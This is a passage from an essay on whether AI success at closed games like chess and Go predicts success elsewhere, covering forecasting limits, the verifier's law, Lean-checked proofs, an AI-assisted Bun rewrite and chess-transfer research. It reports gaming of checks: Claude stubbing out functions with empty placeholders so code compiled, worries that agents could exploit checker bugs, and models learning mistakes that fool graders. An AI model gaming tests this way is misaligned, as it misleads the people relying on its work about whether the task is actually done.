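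Limits on human prediction also apply to machines when they come from the information available. Larrick and Feiler point out that the predictability of a task, given all the available cues, caps how well anyone can do over time. No person or machine can learn to predict a fair coin. Missing cases limit both in the same way. If a firm never hired low scorers, its records contain no evidence of how they would have worked.

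But Kahneman and Klein themselves describe a large difference between people and machines when cues are weak. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Formulas find weak cues more easily and apply them the same way every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

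An experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much this consistency helps. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients whose category was already known. For each clinician he built a formula that imitated how that clinician used the test scores, and he tried both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though it had no extra information, because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

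Machines may therefore outperform people in settings where people cannot become skilled. The formulas in those 136 studies were often wrong, but less often than the experts. A chess program that is better than every human is also extremely good at chess, but a program could be superhuman at predicting suicide attempts and still make many mistakes. People who associate "superhuman" with chess are likely to expect far too much from such a program.

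Simple formulas also need conditions that partly resemble those of a closed game. Kahneman and Klein list five: a set of variables that people trust, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to cover the cost, and little chance that the situation will change. Loan approval meets these conditions fairly well, and lenders have largely handed it over to formulas, but most of a shopkeeper's decisions don't meet them.

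Machines may also depend less on their own practice. Larrick and Feiler stress that people get around poor personal feedback by learning from others. People can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without testing them, and medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. A language model starts with much of this shared knowledge. It could know from reading that unwashed hands spread typhoid, which the New York physician did not learn from treating patients. But it will also absorb shared mistakes, which can last for centuries, as doctors' belief in bloodletting did.

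The premise therefore holds for limits that come from the world, but it is weaker for limits that come from human memory, attention and lifespan. Anyone arguing that games are special for machines too has to show that the world's limits are the ones that matter.

### A ceiling on skill

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that games give people misleading intuitions about superhuman AI. Machines easily beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that few real tasks depend on this kind of speed, and where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool and people stay in charge of the whole system. They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, a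 person adds almost nothing to the program, but they expect this to be rare.

Many other tasks, in their view, have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and people already perform close to that limit. Forecasting shows how such a limit works. Suppose that an event has probability p, given everything that anyone could know at the time, and that a forecaster gives it probability q. A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between q and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The average score is then

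average score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the second term. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster who says 0.7 will average 0.21, and a person who says 0.6 will average 0.22. The perfect forecaster scores better in the long run, but only slightly. Chess has no first term, because nothing in the game happens by chance and both players can see the whole board. A chess player can keep gaining from more skill until play is perfect, and perfect play may be far beyond any human.

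The calculation holds the available information fixed. A forecaster who finds an unpublished poll, or connects two facts that everyone else has missed, may have good reason to forecast 0.9, which would lower the average score to 0.09. Finding more information can lower a limit that comes from missing information, but not one that comes from chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leads them to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that it is hard to say how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or limited patience. They also discount existing tests of persuasion, which measure whether someone believes a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity. People have little at stake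 in either case, so these tests don't show whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the prediction difficult to test, because an experiment that persuaded people to do themselves serious harm would be unethical.

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group, which expects very rapid progress in AI, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level. The best person in a village is worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and better tools keep raising the record. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. By 2010 it would have been the exceptional amateurs whom Tetlock called superforecasters,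 and by 2020 teams of them. The group compares treating today's best performance as the limit to concluding that the speed of light is 25 miles an hour because the fastest runner reaches that speed.

The reply is right that experts' past record does not show how accurate forecasts can be, and Tetlock's results support it. Foxes did better than hedgehogs on the same kind of questions, so the typical expert was not close to the best possible forecast. Tetlock also warned, in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, that nobody knows what is impossible until people have seriously tried. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, goes further and describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, comparing them with past confidence about chess.

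But a history of broken records does not show how much forecasting can still improve. Each new method may bring a smaller gain than the last, as the formula above implies if people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

The two sides also disagree about how quickly a machine can learn outside a game. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle, in which better driving brought in better data. Developers could not expand each round of road testing as freely because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the cars' slow progress probably reflects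 how much data their software needs. That seems fair for driving, where a learner gets feedback every second, but it applies much less to a drug trial or an economic policy, where even a fast learner has to wait for the result.

Much of the disagreement is about how many important tasks resemble forecasting an election, where a perfect forecaster would score a few hundredths of a point better than a good one with the same information. The AI Futures Project mentions energy generation as a field where it is less plausible that people are near the maximum. Physics sets the limit there, and people can keep approaching it with better designs.

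## The case that it depends on whether results can be checked

A third group of writers thinks that whether somebody can check each result easily and reliably matters more than whether the task is a closed game or part of an open world. Where such checks are possible, they argue, developers can give almost any task the kind of feedback that Go provides, and the success of Go programs is a fair forecast of what similar training will achieve. Elsewhere, success at games is weak evidence that the training method will carry over.

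### The verifier's law

The best-known version of this view comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei begins with the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

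Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task is easy to check in this sense to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the check follows the real quality of the solution closely;
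- solutions can be ranked from worse to better, and don't simply pass or fail.

The last property matters because a check can be fast and accurate without helping a program learn. A login page checks a guess at a 40-digit password instantly and without error, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Training needs at least a few early successes to build on. Wei notes that developers can get a graded score from a pass-or-fail check by averaging it over many examples, but averaging doesn't help if every example fails.

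Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. He asked how far an AI system can "practice" a task, which requires that the system can start over, that it can make many attempts, and that an automatic process can reward each one. Karpathy is less strict than Wei about tasks that don't meet these conditions. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, which reports on a 2026 talk, he thinks all work can be automated eventually and that checkability mainly determines the order in which this happens.

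Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones.

### Turning a task into a training game

Writing a mathematical proof does not look much like a game, but developers can give it the same parts:

1. **State.** The model sees the statement it has to prove and whatever it has proved so far.
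2. **Action.** It writes the next step, or a whole proof.
3. **Checker.** A separate program goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it. No person reads it.
4. **Many attempts.** Developers reset the problem and let the model try again, perhaps a thousand times in parallel.
5. **Reward.** An accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Training then makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely, and the loop starts again with other statements.

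Wei points out that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Reading someone else's program for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of programs. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition.

A checker is useful after training too, because it lets a model keep trying on the job. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

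chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time. A checker can then pick out a successful one. Without a checker, somebody would have to find it among 500 attempts that may all look plausible.

### A checker as strict as the rules of chess

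Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which authors spell out every step so that a computer can check it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every proof must pass through a small trusted program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, much as chess software blocks illegal moves. The author's reputation and the argument's plausibility make no difference. The kernel also rejects correct arguments that leave a step to the reader, but the only consequence is that the author has to try again.

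The Riemann hypothesis was Lean's hardest test. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove this conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, far more than any referee could read.

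Andrew Sutherland of MIT had results within hours. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) list 175,187 modules, all of which compiled without errors. Two kernels written independently of Lean's accepted the full proof, one in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

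Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must judge whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner describes a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but he has not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers now encourage people to run several checkers written by different authors, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Few other kinds of work have a checker that people have tried so hard to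 break.

### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed results including new limits on how densely spheres can fill space and the disproof of a long-standing conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes. OpenAI followed with 377 results in October. Most came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof.

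The theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by a result about multiplying grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n^ω steps when n is large. The school method gives ω = 3, Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many experts came to believe the true value was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

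OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform came out on the same day, 24 November. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and MRI scanners use it constantly. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI settled this for linear circuits, a theoretical model that counts only weighted sums of two values. The minimum in that model is about N times the square root of log N.

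The result comes with a Lean proof. Within a day a blogger had rebuilt it in about four hours on a desktop-class computer and confirmed that the checking tools reject a version with a deliberately altered theorem. But according to Maier, very little will change in practice. With a million samples the logarithm is roughly 20, and replacing it with its square root would cut operations four- or fivefold at most. Real software also spends much of its time moving data, which the operation count leaves out. No tool comparable to Lean exists for checking whether the theorem is useful.

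These results fit the verifier's law well, though they don't show how much of the success came from being able to check answers. Mathematics also has a huge written literature to learn from, and people had already stated many of these problems precisely.

### The Bun port

A case from software has a weaker checker and a more practical result. People download Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and they kept having to fix crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many of these errors, but the program had 535,496 lines, and Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would need about a year to port it by hand.

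Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to rewrite Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before the other 1,445. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. The first complete draft did not run. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through them. Then they turned to Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

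Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six versions of Bun for different computers. He also checked that Claude had not skipped or deleted any tests. This was sensible because when he first asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing.

Even so, the port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. In one case, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that kind of line out of release builds, so a necessary step disappeared. Sumner has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in how the port is seen. But Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

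The port was a particularly favourable task. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and its tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. A team building a new product has to decide what the product should do before anyone can write tests for it.

### How much work can be made checkable?

Even in the Bun project, no test covered the decision to attempt the port. Sumner notes that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, and he did not expect this one to work, but he settled the matter by trying it for a few days. When attempts take less time and effort, people can sometimes run a trial instead of relying on judgement, so the checkable part of a job may grow as AI improves.

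But there is good evidence the rest of the job is lagging. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, added tasks requiring judgement to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Both groups tested AI on AI research, where models have plenty of relevant reading and can run experiments on a computer. Fields without those advantages are unlikely to be easier.

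Real work inside AI companies shows a similar pattern. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that benchmark scores imply models can complete 80% of the time with figures from actual use. The benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because one side is an extrapolation and messy work is hard to time, but a gap that large is difficult to explain by measurement error alone.

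The verifier's law can also become circular. If people call a task checkable only after AI has mastered it, no failure could count against the law. Wei avoids this by listing in advance the properties that make a task checkable, and a fair test would have to score tasks on his list before training begins. The law also doesn't imply that AI will be bad at tasks that are hard to check. Language models write passable letters and essays because they learned from people's writing, as Cicero did for Diplomacy. Little of their writing skill comes from the kind of training used for Go.

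### Graders that are themselves models

Optimists hope to build checks for work that lacks them. Developers can ask a second model to grade an essay or a business plan against a list of criteria, or place an agent in a simulated company where its decisions have consequences. Sumner used model graders alongside his tests. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. They found bugs that the compiler had not caught.

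The difficulty is that a grader can make mistakes, and many attempts multiply them. Suppose that a model gets a task right with probability p, and that the grader passes every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

share of passed answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof (f is practically zero), so almost every proof it accepts is right, even when success is rare. But if only one answer in 100 is right (p = 0.01) and the grader passes one wrong answer in 100 (f = 0.01), only about half of the passed answers are right. A model trained on them may learn to produce the kind of mistake that passes.

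More graders can help. If an answer must pass two graders that each make such errors independently, f falls to 1 in 10,000 and the share rises to 99%. But two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so their errors will not be independent. METR's results are also discouraging, since the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a grader would need that kind of judgement.

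Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares this doubt. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the venture capital firm Wing, quotes him as 90% sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Much of his remaining doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Readers may never agree on whether a novel is good. It would be clear whether a crew had reached Mars, but only years after the planners had made their choices, and hardly anyone could afford a second attempt.

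## Do people who master chess decide better elsewhere?

A grandmaster, unlike a chess program, can attempt any task, so chess players offer the oldest test of whether those who master a closed game also decide well outside it. Many people have assumed that they do. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1786 that "life is a kind of chess" and that the game teaches foresight and caution (Islam, Lee and Nicholas, 2019, *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*). Armenia and Poland have since made chess lessons compulsory in primary schools.

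Researchers have tested whether chess players decide better elsewhere by giving chess experts unfamiliar decisions to make, and by teaching chess to children. Testing experts shows whether good players also do well at other things, but only teaching chess can show whether chess is the reason.

### The centipede game

Economists use the centipede game to test whether people reason backwards from the end of a game. Two players take turns. The player whose turn it is can stop and take the larger share of a pot of money, or pass, which doubles the pot and hands the decision to the other player. Both of the main experiments with chess players used these amounts:

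| Turn | Who decides | First player gets, if the game stops here | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At turn 6, the second player gets $128 for stopping and $64 for passing, so a player who cares only about money will stop. The first player can foresee this, and so will stop at turn 5 for $64 rather than pass and get $32. At turn 4, the second player will stop for $32 rather than pass and get $16. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should take $4 at once. Game theorists call this backward induction, and chess players do something similar when they work back from a checkmate to the move that forces it. If both players reason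 this way here, they get $5 in total, when passing at every turn would have given them $320.

Hardly any ordinary player follows this advice. In an early experiment at Caltech, only one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported that 69% of chess players at tournaments in Spain stopped immediately. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a tutorial that reworks their data, puts the figure for students at 7.5%. It also reports that all 26 grandmasters stopped immediately, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, who rank just below them.

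Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that backward induction is second nature to expert chess players. But a player who sees the argument should stop only if the opponent is likely to act on it too. Suppose that the first player passes, planning to stop at turn 3, and that the second player passes with probability q. The first player can then expect

16q + 2(1 − q) dollars

which is more than $4 whenever q is above 1/7. Stopping at once is therefore the better choice only against an opponent who is at least 86% likely to stop at the next turn. The experimenters' own laboratory results suggest how much these expectations matter. When students played against chess players, the games came close to what the theory predicts. The students had no chess skill to draw on, so the change probably came at least partly from what they expected their opponents to do.

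### Race to 100

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) ran the same game with 206 players at two large American chess tournaments and found almost the opposite. Only 3.9% of the first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. Nearly 45% of the games reached turn 5. Of the players who reached the last turn, 37% passed, which was certain to cost them $64. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but "this man is my friend. I can trust him."

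These players did better by ignoring the textbook answer, which is to take the $4 at the start. About nine in ten second players passed at turn 2, far more than the one in seven needed to make passing at the start worthwhile, and first players who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average. A grandmaster who took the $4 would have made a poor decision, because the reasoning behind it, though correct, assumes a perfectly selfish opponent.

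To find out whether the players could reason backwards at all, Levitt and colleagues had the same pairs play Race to 100. Players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10 and the other gets nothing, so generosity and trust hardly come into it. A player who brings the total to 90 is certain to win, because the opponent must leave it somewhere from 91 to 99. By the same argument, whoever reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on back to 10. If players may add any number up to m, the winning totals are

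100 − (m + 1), 100 − 2(m + 1), 100 − 3(m + 1), …

When m is 9, the second player can always win by making the total 10. When m is 10, the totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, and the first player can win by starting with 1.

In 57% of the games with numbers up to 9, somebody reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. With numbers up to 10, somebody played without a mistake from the start in only 13% of the games, and in nearly two-thirds nobody took control until the total had reached 78 or more. Both versions need the same reasoning, but Levitt and colleagues suspect that round numbers made the pattern easier to spot in the first, since even a player who isn't reasoning backwards may notice an opponent who keeps landing on 60, 70 and 80. Practice helped a little, as pairs who had already played the version with round numbers were about twice as likely to solve the other one early.

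Grandmasters solved the easier version at their first chance half the time, compared with 39% of all players. Levitt and colleagues tested nobody who didn't play chess, so their data can't show that chess players did better than other people. In a similar but shorter game that another team ran, 14% of the subjects found the solution on their first move, so the chess players' 13% in the harder version doesn't suggest much of an advantage.

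Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped immediately. Players who showed no skill at the race passed about as often as these fifteen. Stopping early in the centipede game is therefore a poor measure of backward reasoning, which weakens any conclusion drawn from the Spanish result about how chess players think.

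Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player, while Levitt's could only assume it. Levitt's pairs also played three games together, but they didn't know this in advance, and those who played the centipede game first stopped at once even less often than the rest. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players are used to cooperating, since some agree on draws in advance or arrange to split the prize money 60–40. None of this obviously accounts for a gap between 69% and 4%. Chess experts made opposite choices in the two studies, so nobody could have predicted what a player would do from a chess title alone.

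A larger experiment also found little sign that chess skill carries over to other tasks. In *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, Bühren and Frank (2012) ran a guessing game with more than 6,000 chess players. In the game's usual form, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. But most people stop after a step or two, so a player who picks 0 usually loses. To win, a player has to judge how far others will reason. Grandmasters behaved much like everyone else, even when they faced only players of about their own strength, and Bühren and Frank concluded that chess players' skills are specific to chess.

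### Able people take up chess

Strong chess players do beat other people on some tasks. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, compared 25 strong Argentine players, seven of them grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age. They chose two tasks for what they share with chess. In the Tower of London puzzle, a person moves balls between pegs to match a target, which requires thinking several moves ahead. The other task asks questions with a tempting wrong answer, much as chess players have to resist the first move that comes to mind. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5.

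| Task | Chess players | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London puzzles solved | 98% | 72% |
| Trick questions answered correctly | 69% | 25% |
| Chose a larger sum later over a smaller sum now | 49% | 24% |
| Chose a gamble worth more on average than the sure gain | 59% | 40% |

Most of these gaps are large, but the sample is small. The chess players were still far from ideal decision makers. The gambles in the last row included a choice between a 90% chance of $5,000 and a certain $1,000, and the players turned down gambles like this about four times in ten. The two other sets of gambles showed little evidence of a difference between the groups.

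Even a large gap between chess players and other people could have several causes. Chess may have taught the players to plan and to wait, or people who plan well and don't mind waiting may be more likely to take up chess and keep at it. The players may also have tried harder. In earlier research on the Tower of London planning task, chess players spent much longer planning than other people did, and when the researchers limited thinking time, the gap shrank enough that it could have been due to chance. Campitelli and colleagues say their study can't show whether chess caused the differences.

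Psychologists use "transfer" to mean that learning one thing improves another, and "selection" to mean that people who already have high ability choose the activity. Selection alone could produce every gap in the table. It would also explain a wider pattern that Sala and Gobet (2017) describe in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of general ability, which puts the average player ahead of roughly 69% of non-players. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones.

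The difference between selection and transfer matters to anyone who acts on these results. An employer who knows nothing else about two applicants has some reason to prefer the chess master, since the title is weak evidence of general ability, whatever the cause of that ability. Parents who pay for chess lessons to make their daughter a better manager are relying on transfer. If selection explains the whole gap, the employer's inference still holds, but the lessons won't make the daughter a better manager.

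### Teaching chess to find out

To test whether learning chess improves other skills, researchers can teach it to some children and not to others, then compare them on unrelated tests. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 24 such studies, with 40 measured effects and about 5,200 young people. On average, the children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, which would put a typical chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the others. The effect was larger for mathematics (0.38) than for reading (0.25), and it grew with the length of the course.

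Most of the studies compared chess pupils with children who did nothing extra, so the gains may not come from chess itself. Chess lessons also give children a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and the impression that somebody expects them to improve, and any of these can raise test scores for a while. Studies can rule out these explanations with an active control group, in which the comparison children also take up something new and demanding that they believe will help.

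Related kinds of training have shown smaller gains when the control group was also given an activity. In their 2017 review, Sala and Gobet found that music lessons improved children's test results by 0.25 standard deviations compared with children who did nothing extra, but by only 0.03 compared with these active control groups. For exercises meant to improve working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, the gain fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10.

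In 2019, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results for chess, music, video games and memory training in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, using stricter standards. They excluded studies that had not tested the children beforehand and studies in which the children had chosen the activity themselves, because children who choose an activity may already differ from those who don't. Only six of the original 24 chess studies met all their standards. With three others added, the average effect across the nine studies fell to 0.13. In the three with active control groups, it was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.25.

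Sala and colleagues found that memory training improves performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. After allowing for weak control groups and journals' tendency to publish successes, they found no far transfer to loosely related abilities. They call this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". The evidence is strong for memory training, where they had 70 comparisons with active control groups. The three chess studies could not support so broad a statement by themselves, and their margin of error leaves room for a modest benefit. The case against far transfer from chess therefore relies on the assumption that chess works like the other activities.

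Other researchers still dispute the general conclusion. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, respond to an article in which 48 specialists called for more funding and to an analysis that found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. They argue that the analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer, which would hide the difference. They also object that researchers often call a control group active when its members only filled in questionnaires. Another defence of training is that it may help some people even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that it would then have to harm others, and nobody has suggested why a memory exercise would do that. Their reply is convincing against large benefits, but a small gain for a few people could easily go unnoticed. They accept that too few chess studies have active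 control groups.

Randomised trials have given little support to the idea that chess lessons improve other abilities. Islam and colleagues report that an earlier trial in England found no effect on mathematics, reading or science. They then ran their own trial in rural Bangladesh, where almost none of the children knew the game. They randomly assigned eight schools to lessons from experienced coaches and eight to a comparison group. The course lasted 30 hours and the sample was 569 pupils, according to the research network J-PAL. The chess pupils scored higher in mathematics on national exams nine to ten months later. But this gain was no longer convincing once Islam and colleagues corrected for having tested many outcomes, some of which were likely to look good by chance. They found no significant effect on creativity, attention or other school subjects.

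The one surviving result was that the chess pupils were more willing to take risks almost a year after the lessons. If that holds up elsewhere, learning chess changes a preference outside the game, but the change is not clearly an improvement in judgement. Islam and colleagues cite research linking greater caution in children with fewer disciplinary problems and a better chance of finishing high school.

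*Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development* (2025) also reports gains in young children's attention, memory and logical thinking. As with the earlier gains, the question is whether the comparison children were doing something equally new and demanding.

### From people to machines

Psychologists have a good explanation for why chess skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. A master recognises tens of thousands of typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that go with them. This knowledge makes the master strong at chess, but it doesn't help in a shop, where those arrangements never occur. According to a theory from 1901, learning transfers to the extent that two tasks share elements, so learning algebra should help with geometry but not with Chinese.

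The theory may hold for machines too, since knowledge doesn't help any learner with a task that doesn't use it. AlphaZero is an extreme case, because it knows only its game. But the training studies measured only how a short course affects children who have already spent years learning about the world. A developer can train a language model on far more chess than any child could play, and can mix it with other training in any proportion. Psychologists also have considerable evidence that people's working memory and ability to solve new problems are hard to improve by practice. Developers don't face that limit in the same form, because they can build a larger model and train it for longer.

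The studies of people also cannot show whether a training method will work on another task. Researchers cannot erase a grandmaster's memory and retrain the same brain from scratch, but DeepMind did roughly this with software when it used one method for chess, shogi and Go. Chess lessons have failed to improve other skills, which is a reason to doubt that a chess-trained program could manage a shop. It is very weak evidence about what the program's developers could achieve by training a new system on shops.

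Developers can separate selection from transfer more cleanly than psychologists can, because they can give extra chess training to one of two identical models. They would still need an active control, so the other model should get the same amount of training on something else, such as crosswords. Otherwise, a later difference in shopkeeping could come from extra training in general rather than from chess.

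## What chess and Go programs carried out of their games

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A year earlier, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the winning machine did not play as people do.

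### Deep Blue

Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that chess has too many continuations for a machine to look at them all, so a good program would have to pick out the promising moves as a person does. Their program considered only moves that served a goal, such as keeping the king safe. Deep Blue instead relied mostly on fast brute-force search.

If each position offers 35 moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion. Several people, including Newell and Simon, invented a shortcut called alpha-beta, in which the program drops a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. If the program tries the best moves first, it reaches the same answer after examining about 2 × 35^3 positions, or roughly 86,000.

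Deep Blue used 480 chips that only generated and evaluated chess positions, up to 200 million a second. The chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, such as open lines for the rooks. IBM's engineers set the weights of these features largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match.

Very little of this was useful elsewhere. The chips could only play chess, and the 8,000 features described only chess. IBM talked about drug design and financial modelling, but those were uses for the general-purpose parallel computer that housed the chips. The search needs a short list of replies and a quick way of judging who is ahead. Go offers about 250 moves per position, and nobody managed to write a formula that could judge its positions well. John McCarthy, who invented alpha-beta, pointed out that chess programs rely on "the limited effective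 branching of the chess move tree", as Chess Programming Wiki quotes him. He also complained that his field had behaved like geneticists who spend decades breeding fruit flies for racing, which produces fast flies but only some science.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples, so nobody had to write a formula for it. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. That network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from such games to estimate who would win. AlphaZero trained without human games and merged the two networks into one.

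| Part of AlphaZero | What it does | What it takes from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Reads a position, gives every move a probability, and estimates the result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win) | A complete description of the position and a fixed set of moves |
| Tree search | Explores about 800 continuations before each move in training | Rules that give the exact position after any move |
| Self-play | Plays both sides until the game ends | Free games without limit, and opponents bound by the same rules |
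| Training | Adjusts the network towards what the search chose and who won | A result that nobody can dispute |

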